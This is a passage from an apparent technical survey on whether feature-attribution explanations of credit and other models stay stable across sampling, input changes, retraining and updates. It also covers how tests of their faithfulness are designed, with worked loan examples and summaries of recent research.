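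Another option is to summarise the background instead of sampling it. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests k-means, which groups similar past applicants and replaces each group with one typical member. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much better, but often on a different answer from the one obtained using the full training data as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from this reference in 89% of comparisons with k-means, and in only 6% with random rows. The k-means scores were calculated correctly, but for a different comparison group, so a bank that chose k-means for its consistency would have unintentionally changed what it was comparing applicants with.

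Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of several runs instead of a single result, as in Alice's table. As an illustrative cut-off, they suggest treating a feature as reliable if it is in the top three in at least four out of five runs. No feature in Alice's case meets it. Reporting the spread doesn't give her three reasons, but it lets a later reader see that the software could not single out three, which a list from one run would not show.

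Storing the random seed is the easiest remedy but the least effective, because it makes the result repeatable without making it more accurate. If the bank's seed selects the first two past applicants in the loan example, every rerun will put debts at 1.5 and searches at zero, although searches rank first when the full background is used. A fixed seed can also hide the problem. The sampling function in SHAP uses seed 0 by default, so an analyst who never changes it will see identical lists every time and may take this as a sign of accuracy.

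A fixed seed may not guarantee repeatable results. SHAP's developers changed how its sampling function draws rows in version 0.42, and they caution that the same seed may give different results before and after the change. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP by default selects only ten features to receive scores, so rerunning an old case with 16 features could leave some without scores. Hwang and colleagues also note that the seed setting for subsets does not control all of KernelSHAP's internal randomness. Storing the background rows and the library version is safer than relying on a seed.

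### Small changes to the input

None of these remedies deals with changes to the application itself. Researchers call an explanation locally stable if it can move only a limited distance when the input moves slightly. Writing e(x) for the list of scores for input x, this means

‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖ for every x′ within a distance r of x

where the bars measure distance and L is a number called the Lipschitz constant. A small L means a steady explanation. Researchers usually consider only changes that leave the model's prediction the same.

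For a simple model, one can work out such a guarantee by hand. Compared with the typical applicant (1, 2), an applicant with three searches and debts of D has Shapley values of 2.5 × (D − 1) for debts and (D + 1)/2 for searches. If the bank has recorded D wrongly by 0.1, the value for debts is off by 0.25 and the value for searches by 0.05. Debts rank first whenever D is above 1.5, and the bank refuses the loan only when D is above about 1.67. So an error in D cannot change the order of the reasons unless it also reverses the refusal.

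A decision tree's attributions can change abruptly at its thresholds. If a tree treats incomes above and below 41,220 differently, its output jumps at that point. Shapley values add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, so at least one of them must jump too. Computing them exactly removes the variation between runs but not these jumps between near-identical inputs.

For large models, researchers often make small random changes to the input and record how much the explanation changes. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that no finite number of samples can cover every way an input with many features could change, so it also searches for the worst-case change, taking 100 steps from each of three starting points. This search may find a bad case that random sampling missed, but a bad case may exist even if the search finds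 none.

A certificate closes this gap by proving that no change within a given distance can alter the explanation. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, do this for saliency maps. They first simplify the map by marking each pixel as important or unimportant, depending on whether its score is in, say, the top half. They then add random noise to the image 100 times and recompute the map each time. A pixel passes if they can be 99.9% confident that it would get the same mark in more than 75% of all noisy copies. A theorem then guarantees that this mark stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

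R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where σ is the noise level, τ is the 75% requirement, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed map made from the noisy copies, not to the map the original method would have produced. It also covers only very small changes to the input. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in one of these images, the permitted distance allows a change of less than 0.0003 in each. Many pixels get no certificate at all. Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, and for integrated gradients at the level of individual pixels, almost none were certified. When they raised the requirement from 75% to 95%, the certified share fell to zero for every method, because 100 noisy copies were too few to establish it.

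A high pass rate isn't necessarily a good sign, either, because an explanation that ignores the input is perfectly stable. When the researchers applied the plain gradient to the last layer of some networks, it produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Those maps did very well on certification but located the relevant object no better than chance.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use the word "stability" for something else. They keep only the features that an explanation selects, hide the rest, and check whether the model's prediction survives when they put a few hidden features back. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph that were enough for the model to recognise a sea turtle, but adding three more patches changed the answer to a coral reef. They estimate how often the prediction survives by trying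 random additions. To get within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials, which is 738 for an error of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Earlier certificates of this type required a smoothed version of the model, which was often less accurate, while this one works on the model as it is. But it concerns whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction. It does not guarantee that a near-identical applicant would get the same list, so a bank that files a "stability certificate" needs to state which kind it has.

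Noise-based certificates suit photographs better than credit files, because adding noise to a credit file can produce impossible values, such as 2.13 recent searches. But a credit file is short, so a bank can list the plausible errors in an application, such as a rounded income or a search counted twice, rerun the exact explanation for each, and record whether the same reasons rank highest.

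## Retraining and updating the model

Even if a bank calculates its attributions exactly, the reasons for a decision can change when it retrains the model. Two training runs on similar data can produce models that give an applicant the same score for different reasons.

### Same score, different reasons

Suppose a lender has two measures of income. One, u, comes from the application form, and the other, v, comes from the applicant's bank statements. Both count standard deviations above or below the average, so an average applicant has u = v = 0. The two are near copies, because people who report a low income usually have low deposits too. Two training runs produce these models, in which a higher score is safer:

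model 1: 2u + 0.1v

model 2: 0.1u + 2v

The lender refuses anyone who scores below −1.5. An applicant with u = v = −1 scores −2.1 on both models, so the lender refuses the loan whichever model it uses.

For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Model 1 therefore gives −2 to u and −0.1 to v, while model 2 gives −0.1 to u and −2 to v. The main reason for the refusal is the application form under model 1 and the bank statements under model 2.

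Both lists are correct, because the models rely on different features. Suppose a clerk mistyped the income on another applicant's form, so that u = −1 but v = 0. Model 1 gives a score of −2 and refuses the loan, while model 2 gives −0.1 and approves it. The models make different decisions only for the few people whose two incomes don't match.

Conditional Shapley values seem to remove the difference between the explanations, but only by giving v half the credit for model 1's score, although v has a twentieth of the weight of u. If u and v are perfectly correlated, knowing one means knowing the other, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole −2.1 and the second gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −1.05 for each feature in both models.

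This agreement requires a perfect correlation. If the correlation is 0.9, the conditional values for model 1 are about −1.15 for u and −0.96 for v, and the two values are swapped for model 2. The gap is much smaller than before, but the top reason still changes between the models.

### The impossibility theorem for rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do, whether or not those scores describe the model correctly. A stable ranking stays the same whichever model the training run produces. A complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties, which is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients, whose scores add up to a total.

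The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and some other model scores the second higher. Here, model 1 scores u higher and model 2 scores v higher. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. Putting u first is unfaithful to model 2 and putting v first is unfaithful to model 1, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

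The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The full project contains 305 theorems and lemmas based on 16 axioms, though the central theorem uses none of the axioms. While checking, the researchers also found two contradictions in their original assumptions. For example, they had assumed that in any collection of models, each correlated feature dominates equally often, which is false if the collection contains the same model many times.

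The theorem nearly restates its assumption, since no single order of two features can match models that rank them differently. Its practical importance depends on how often training produces such models. The paper gives a general reason to expect them. If two features play the same role in the data, swapping them inside a model produces another model that is just as accurate, with the attributions swapped. A training procedure that treats the two features alike is equally likely to produce either model, and therefore either order.

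The size of the gap depends on the type of model. XGBoost uses gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on u, it captures much of the information that u and v share, so later trees gain less from using v. In an idealised version of this process, the favoured feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 that is 5.3 times as much, but the researchers measured ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5. A random forest builds its trees independently, so these chance advantages tend to even out. Lasso, a linear method, instead keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the others, which get no credit.

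### How often rankings change

To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and called a dataset unstable if at least one pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

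A single unstable pair among hundreds is enough to count toward these figures, so they do not mean that 68% of explanations change. The survey also ranked features by their average importance across many cases, so it doesn't directly show what happens to one applicant. A simulation of 10,000 loan applications addresses that more closely. The applications had five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. Among the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% had a top reason that depended on which of 25 models the researchers used. The top reason would presumably differ less often between any two of those models. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which an applicant might not see as very different.

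Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lending company, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86. But age contributed about three times as much to the model's output, so retraining never reversed their order. The researchers found no unstable pairs in this dataset. A bank can't tell from a table of correlations whether the reasons it gives will change, so it has to test its own model.

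The seed matters only if training uses randomness. The survey's models each used random samples of the rows and features. When the researchers turned this sampling off, XGBoost gave identical rankings for every seed. The rankings became unstable again when they trained it on different 80% samples of the data. A bank can therefore make training repeatable, but the order of correlated features may still change when it retrains on data that includes new loans.

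### Averaging over models

The paper's remedy is to give up completeness. In its method, called DASH, the bank trains about 25 models with different seeds, averages their attributions, and reports a tie when the average difference between two features' attributions is small compared with its variation across models. The deployed model stays the same, and the other models are used only to explain it.

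Averaging across models 1 and 2 gives each feature −1.05, the same tie that the conditional version gives when the features are perfectly correlated. In tests on artificial data, single models reversed the order of correlated features in 16–19% of comparisons, while averages of 25 models did so in 3–4%. In the loan simulation, averaging made the top reason stable for every refused applicant, and types of income tied in 12.3% of cases.

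Some pairs of features need many more models. For two nearly identical measurements of tumours in a breast cancer dataset, the order still changed in about 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The paper's formula suggests that reducing this to 5% would take about 120 models. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but that probably means little, because the experiment had only 50 models to draw from.

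Repeating the explanation of a single model reduces variation between SHAP runs, but it does not help here. In the same artificial data, resampling the explanation left the rate of reversals at 16–19%. The researchers also found that, for a neural network trained on the breast cancer data, redrawing SHAP's background rows made 11% of feature pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 87% unstable. On their two large datasets, however, Hwang and colleagues found that redrawing the rows mattered more than retraining. One likely reason is that they explained individual cases, whereas the breast cancer figures are averages over many cases, which cancels out much of the sampling noise.

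Averaging shows what this kind of model tends to learn from this kind of data, but it is a poor way to explain a refusal, because only one of the 25 models refused the applicant. Suppose that was model 1, and u was wrong because of a clerical error. An applicant could not tell from a letter listing u and v as equal reasons that correcting u would reverse the decision, while correcting v would change the score by only 0.1. The paper makes a similar distinction between explaining one model and explaining a population of models. For people debugging a deployed model, it recommends showing that model's own attributions, with a warning about instability, beside the average. A bank should keep both in its file for the same reason.

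### Models of different types

Retraining usually keeps the same type of model, but a bank may replace a simple formula with a more accurate set of decision trees. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied how much the reasons differ when models of different types agree on the decision. The study covered 24 datasets and five models: three similar tree-based methods (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest, and logistic regression, a linear method. It used only the test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total.

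Across 93,510 pairwise comparisons of the models' SHAP rankings, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 76.8% of pairs, the rankings differed in at least one of their top three features.

The top features sometimes had very different implications. On a dataset of American adults' incomes, XGBoost mostly ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression chose education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination would notice a possible problem only in the logistic regression list. In COMPAS data on criminal defendants, for those whom both models rated high-risk, XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression to age.

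Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between features. In a linear model, the attribution for an applicant's debts depends only on those debts, not on how many times the applicant has recently applied for credit. A tree-based model can learn that debts matter more for people with many recent applications, as in the D × H example. More data would not make the linear model's explanations match the tree-based model's, because no linear formula can represent the interaction.

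However, the models agreed only on a yes-or-no prediction. If one model estimates a 55% risk of default and another estimates 95%, both may predict a default, but their attributions add up to different totals. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different scores rather than different reasons for the same score. Models 1 and 2 show that reasons can also differ when the scores are equal.

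A smaller comparison added neural networks and complicated the explanation:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Feature attributions from two neural networks differed almost as much as those from models of different types. Thackshanaramana suggests that this comes from the random starting point and order of training, and acknowledges that the study's theory doesn't cover it. So a bank that replaces one neural network with another cannot assume that the attributions will stay the same.

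The study's central evidence that model type matters is also weaker than it looks. With the data split held fixed, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. The study presents this as proof that training randomness explains none of the gap. But it used XGBoost's default settings, which sample neither rows nor features. As *The Attribution Impossibility* reports, the seed then has no effect, so the experiment probably compared each XGBoost model with a copy of itself. The larger comparison is better evidence because it shows that different tree-based methods agree with each other more than with logistic regression.

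Before choosing a model, a bank could calculate the study's reliability score, which is the average rank correlation between all the candidate models' explanations of one case. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. These cut-offs come from the same data as the results, so they might work less well on other data. But a bank that has already built several candidates could calculate the score without training more models, and a later reader could tell from a low score that the filed reasons depended on which candidate the bank chose.

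### What happens to explanations after an update

Fine-tuning changes a model without retraining it from scratch. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured its effect on saliency maps for chest X-rays. They took three neural networks that had already learned to recognise everyday photographs and trained them to sort X-rays into five categories: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They kept the already trained layers frozen for the first ten rounds of training and let them change in the next ten.

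They compared the maps from rounds 8 and 19, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly in both rounds, so a change in a map couldn't be a side effect of correcting a wrong answer. They marked the highlighted region in each map and divided the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered. A result of 1 means the regions are identical.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
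|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The highlighted regions moved in every network, even though the answers stayed correct. An overlap of 0.383 means that two regions of equal size share only a little over half their area. Which network changed least depended on the attribution method. InceptionV3 was the most stable with LayerCAM, which weights each location separately, while DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++, which gives one weight to each of a layer's internal maps. For InceptionV3's COVID-19 images, the overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other.

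Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about the stability of a model's explanations has to name the attribution method. A hospital that reports only the LayerCAM result for InceptionV3 will make the update look less disruptive than it does under the other method. The experiment doesn't show which method correctly reflects what changed inside the network. Unfreezing the layers is a bigger change than many routine updates, so these overlaps may overstate how much explanations change when a hospital adds a few months of new images.

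A change in saliency maps does not show whether the old explanation still works for the new model. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested directly whether old explanations still work, using card payments. The study used an isolation forest, which detects unusual payments by splitting the data at random and checking how quickly each payment ends up alone. Ozechi trained one model on the earliest 60% of the payments, then divided the rest into four periods and retrained the model for each one. Between 54% and 70% of the features had changed distribution since the original training period, but there was no detectable change in how the features related to fraud.

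Ozechi took the five features that the old model's explanation ranked highest for a payment, replaced them with typical values, and measured how much the new model's score changed. He repeated this with the top five features from the new model's own explanation and with five random features. Replacing the old explanation's features changed the score 72–77% as much as replacing the new explanation's features, and about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing random ones. The gap between the old and new explanations did not widen over the four periods, so it seems to come from replacing the model rather than from the passage of time.

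An old explanation is therefore a fair guide to the new model, but it can't replace a new explanation. Ozechi recommends treating explanations as tied to the model that produced them and regenerating them after each update. The results cover one dataset, one type of detector and one attribution method. The effects were also small in absolute terms. Even the new explanation's top five features changed the score by only about 4%, because the detector spread its reliance over a few hundred features.

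A court looking at an old refusal might have only a new model to explain it with. Ozechi tested the reverse case, applying old explanations to new models. There is no obvious reason to expect new explanations to work better on old decisions, and in the u and v example they fail completely.

### Describing what an update changed

If a bank still has both versions when it makes an update, it can record how the reasons changed. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, do this by subtracting the old attributions from the new ones:

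Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

where A is the old version, B is the new one, and x is the input. Both lists must use the same baseline and explain the same output. Hemmat and Fatemi calculate each attribution by replacing one feature with its baseline value and measuring how far the score falls.

For the applicant with u = v = −1, replacing model 1 with model 2 changes the attribution for u by +1.9 and for v by −1.9. The score stays the same, so a bank that monitors only scores and accuracy would see nothing unusual.

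Hemmat and Fatemi tested the method on 45 updates, covering five types of model and three small datasets. Cosmetic updates, such as changing how a nearest-neighbour model searches its data, left the ten highest-ranked features the same and the attributions almost unchanged. Other updates changed how the model worked, for example by replacing the type of curve that separates two classes. In one such update, the size of the change in attributions had a correlation of 0.998 with the size of the change in output across the test cases.

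The researchers suggest treating an update as harmless if the attributions barely change and more than 90% of the top ten features stay the same. An update is risky if the attributions change a lot with little connection to changes in output, or if relative importance shifts substantially from some features to others. Replacing model 1 with model 2 would fail this check. The exact thresholds are rules of thumb for small tables of data, and the researchers say they are not universal.

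Hemmat and Fatemi also compare the total change in the attributions with the change in the score. A large gap means replacing features one at a time misses interactions between them. The average gap was 0.5 for logistic regression but 29.6 for random forests, so the simple version of the method is much less trustworthy for the tree-based models that many lenders use. They recommend switching to a method whose attributions add up, such as integrated gradients, when the gap is large.

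### Whether this matters for a record about one model

A bank could reply that this is irrelevant to its files, since a new model doesn't make the reasons for an old decision wrong. In terms of the theorem, the bank would give up stability across models, because it only promised to describe one model.

This reply is right if the entry is worded carefully. The entry "In model version 1, compared with an average applicant, u accounted for −2 of the −2.1 points" will still be true after any number of updates. *The Attribution Impossibility* accepts that a ranking from a single model can be faithful to that model, and objects only that it may not be replicable. Replication by another model isn't the right test of a historical fact.

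The same reply applies to part of the paper's argument about discrimination audits. The paper considers a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic, such as a postcode that reflects race, and a correlated feature that doesn't, such as income. If the two are about equally useful, the one that ranks higher varies between training runs, and the paper concludes that an audit of a single model is a coin toss. But if the deployed model relies mainly on postcode, it will treat people differently when their postcode and income point to different decisions, and an audit that finds this is right about that model. Which model the lender gets varies between training runs, so the audit is unreliable only as evidence about the lender's other models, including the next one.

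The reply fails if the bank calculates reasons only when someone asks for them. Suppose the applicant complains after model 2 has replaced model 1, and a clerk runs the old application through the current system. The result is −0.1 for u and −2 for v, which is wrong about the original decision. The clerk would probably not notice, because the new score is −2.1, the same as the score on file. A matching score therefore doesn't prove that the right model produced the explanation. The clerk needs the model version that made the decision, or an explanation saved at the time.

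It also fails if people read the reasons as facts about the applicant. Model 2 fits the same data equally well but barely uses reported income, so the data don't show that the income reported on the form matters more than the income in the bank statements.

The choice of model can also affect what the applicant should do next. If their real income rises to the average, u and v both rise to 0, and either model will accept them. But if u was a clerical error, correcting it raises model 1's score to −0.1 and model 2's only to −2. An applicant who follows the letter's advice and reapplies after the update would be refused again. The letter was true when the bank sent it, but its advice worked only while model 1 was in use. Refusal letters that advise people how to improve their chances should therefore favour reasons that hold across several equally good models, even though the file must also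 record what the deployed model did.

A true record for each applicant doesn't show that the bank treated applicants alike. Two people with identical applications might receive refusals a week apart, one based on the form and the other on bank statements, because the bank updated its model in between. Both refusal letters would be accurate, but the bank couldn't say it had applied the same criteria to both.

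*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) offers a way to measure a related problem, unequal treatment. The thesis defines treatment as equal when the pattern of attributions is statistically independent of protected characteristics such as sex. Mougan Navarro tests this by training a second model to guess people's group from their attributions. If the second model does no better than chance, there is no sign of unequal treatment.

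A bank could use the same test to compare model versions, by checking whether a second model can predict from the attributions alone which version assessed an applicant. This would be easy for models 1 and 2, since u dominates in one and v in the other whenever the two incomes match. To find out whether the update harmed anyone, which this test can't prove, the bank would have to run the earlier applicants through the new version and the later ones through the old version, and see whose decisions change.

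## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

If a bank's software gave "short credit history" as the main reason for every refusal, the reason would be stable but would carry no information about the model. To test whether an attribution is faithful, researchers have to compare it with something the model does. They scramble the model's weights, remove the top-ranked features with or without retraining the model, or build a model whose decision rule they already know.

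### Scrambling the weights

If someone destroys what a model has learned, explanations of its outputs should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step, they recomputed the saliency map and measured how much it resembled the original. In another test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

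Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which finds important regions from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

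An integrated gradients map of a bird still looked like a bird after the researchers randomised several layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even if the slopes are meaningless. Someone judging by eye could accept such a map from a network that had learned nothing useful.

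Later work questioned what the test measures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results depend on how the random weights are chosen. It also suggested that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map might therefore change because of the noise, not because it reflected what the network had learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task. When images contained several objects and different networks had to label different ones, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and passed the test. With only one object in the image, a correct map and an outline of the object may look similar.

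Adebayo and colleagues intended the test for rejecting methods, and it still works as a minimum requirement. Passing it proves little, because even a program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily by producing a different map for every set of weights.

### Removing the top features

A deletion test checks the ranking more directly. The tester replaces the top-ranked feature with a neutral value, then the next, and so on, and records the model's output each time. If the ranking is right, the output should change faster than if the tester removed features in random order. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the top features first.

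*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied both tests to 30 series of sales figures, chosen at random from 174,685. The attribution order clearly beat random order on average. In the deletion test, however, the standard deviation of the effect across series was about as large as its average. The paper therefore claims only that the method is faithful across the whole population of forecasts. A bank defending one refusal would need evidence that the attribution is faithful for that particular decision.

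Another test gave weaker results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. In the linear version of the experiment, the scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects and at −0.05 with their direction.

Removal tests can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight published measures of faithfulness and proved that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model adds 4 points if an applicant has missed payments, a court judgment or both, and 3 points for many recent searches. An applicant with all three problems scores 7. One explanation names missed payments and another names searches. Removing missed payments changes nothing, because the court judgment still adds the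 4 points, while removing searches lowers the score by 3. A test that removes the named feature therefore ranks the searches explanation higher. A test that keeps only the named feature ranks the missed payments explanation higher, because missed payments alone give 4 points and searches alone give 3. The first test checks whether the score depended on the feature, and the second checks whether the feature was enough to produce a high score.

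In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods also depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They proved that this happens even for linear models. For example, suppose a risk score is 3 × D + H, where D is debts in months of income and H is the number of recent searches. An applicant has D = 1 and H = 5. Setting each feature to zero removes 3 points for debts and 5 for searches, so this test favors gradient × input, which ranks searches first. Adding the same small amount of noise to either feature changes the score three times as much for debts, so this test favors the plain gradient, which ranks debts first.

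A photograph full of grey patches is also unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may fall because the input is strange rather than because the model has lost information it relied on. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested both removed information well and kept the images familiar. With most of them, the model confidently recognised objects even in images made entirely of replacement pixels. Insertion tests ranked the methods more consistently, but 80% of the insertion score came from heavily altered images. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that an explanation can get a good insertion score even when the output no longer depends on the internal features that supported the original prediction.

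*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal tests on language models may unfairly penalise some attribution methods, because the amount of information removed depends on how a method spreads its scores. It proposes correcting for that amount.

One way to handle strange inputs is to train the model on them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict what happens when someone alters the input and that the model has been trained to handle such alterations. A bank could train its next model this way, but that would not help with a refusal made by a model trained only on complete applications.

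### Removing and retraining

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester ranks each image's pixels by attribution score, replaces the top ones with uninformative values in both the training and test images, and trains a new model from scratch. Because the new model was trained on altered images, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. Elangovan and Ting note that many popular methods did no better than random rankings in this test.

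*AGOP-IxG* recently adapted ROAR to tabular data on incomes and credit card defaults. For each method, it averaged the attributions over many cases to get a single ranking, then removed between 5% and 50% of the features. Five methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, came within about 2.5% of one another on each dataset, so the test barely distinguished them.

Retraining avoids strange inputs, but it has a serious drawback for a record of why an AI decided, because it replaces the model that made the decision. In the earlier example of a lender with two measures of income, model 1 relied almost entirely on the income reported on the form. If the tester removes reported income and retrains, the new model can use the income from bank statements and lose almost no accuracy. Reported income would then seem unimportant, even though it accounted for nearly all of the original score.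 ROAR measures which information a model of this type needs, so it can't show which information the deployed model used for one applicant.

### Planting a known reason

If researchers know in advance what a model relies on, they can check whether an attribution matches it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand to follow known rules. They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A perfect attribution method would assign all the credit for that response to the trigger word.

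Removing one word at a time scored 1.000, sampled Shapley values 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and integrated gradients 0.040. KernelSHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, so estimation error probably explains much of the gap between them. A single trigger is the easiest case for removing one word at a time. If a prompt contained two trigger words and either was enough, removing just one would change nothing. No method scored above 0.08 on another version of the language model, which responded to the trigger less reliably.

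The benchmark also exposed a fault in the widely used Captum library's version of DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. DeepLIFT should give no credit to features that cannot affect a prediction, but Captum's version gave them a lot. Its average error on one hand-built model was 62.9, and correcting the calculation reduced the error to zero. If the bank's file named only "DeepLIFT", a later reader could not tell which calculation the bank had used.

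Results for tabular data are mixed. *AGOP-IxG* generated data with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the correct answer, and trained neural networks on them. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the features matched the known ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, and how much of the attribution went to irrelevant features in the hardest task.

| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions | Given to irrelevant features, interactions |
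|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 54% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 63% |

These figures may make the methods look worse than they are. The known ranking comes from the rule that generated the data, not from the trained networks. The networks fitted their training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels, so they may have used some irrelevant features. The comparison also favours the paper's own method, since the method's scores and the known ranking are both calculated by multiplying a slope by a distance from the average. In the paper's ROAR test on the income data, that method came last.

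Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the correct answer from those that influence the model. These features can differ even for a good model. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) discusses suppressor variables, which have no direct connection to the answer but help a model filter out noise. For example, a model might use the background of a photograph to correct for the lighting. An attribution that highlights the background would then correctly show what influenced the model, which is what a record of why it decided needs to show, even though the background doesn't identify the object.

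Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore measure importance by altering the input and running the model. Their method builds on a set of artificial bird pictures whose training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a wing doesn't create an unfamiliar input. For tables of data, they lower one feature by a small step and record the change in output. But this also assumes a particular comparison, between the applicant's value and a slightly lower one. If the score is D × H, with D = 2 debts and H = 3 searches, lowering each feature by 1 gives 3 points for debts and 2 for searches. Shapley values that compare the applicant with someone who has one debt and no searches are 1.5 and 4.5. The test would mark these values as wrong, although they are correct for that comparison.

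*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a reason gradually, by adding an artificial shortcut to between 0% and 100% of the training images. As the share rose, the model relied less on the real content of the images, so a faithful method should have given that content less credit. The paper's own method did, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two sets of photographs. This shows that the method can track a change in what a model relies on, but not that its explanation for any one photograph is right.

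### Choosing a method by its scores

There are so many tests that a method's supporters can usually find one it passes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality. Elangovan and Ting describe the LATEC benchmark, in which 20 measures gave conflicting rankings of 17 methods. Some tests are also too easy to be informative. Sarpong and Commey point out that if the test is whether the scores add up to the change in output, methods designed to have this property pass automatically.

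*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 15 methods for explaining image classifiers on nine measures. Several recent methods use a separate image-generating model to choose a baseline and a curved path from it to the photograph. A much simpler method, which averages integrated gradients over several baselines of random noise, came first on seven measures and second on the other two. Kavak and Wachinger also found that the developers of one of the more complex methods had trained part of it on the measure they later used to test it, so its high score on that measure was weak evidence of faithfulness.

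### Whether better scores help people

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied whether these measures predict how useful explanations are to people. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases involved credit, income, health and card fraud. Participants saw a model's risk score, either alone or alongside a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and a short description of each. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features.

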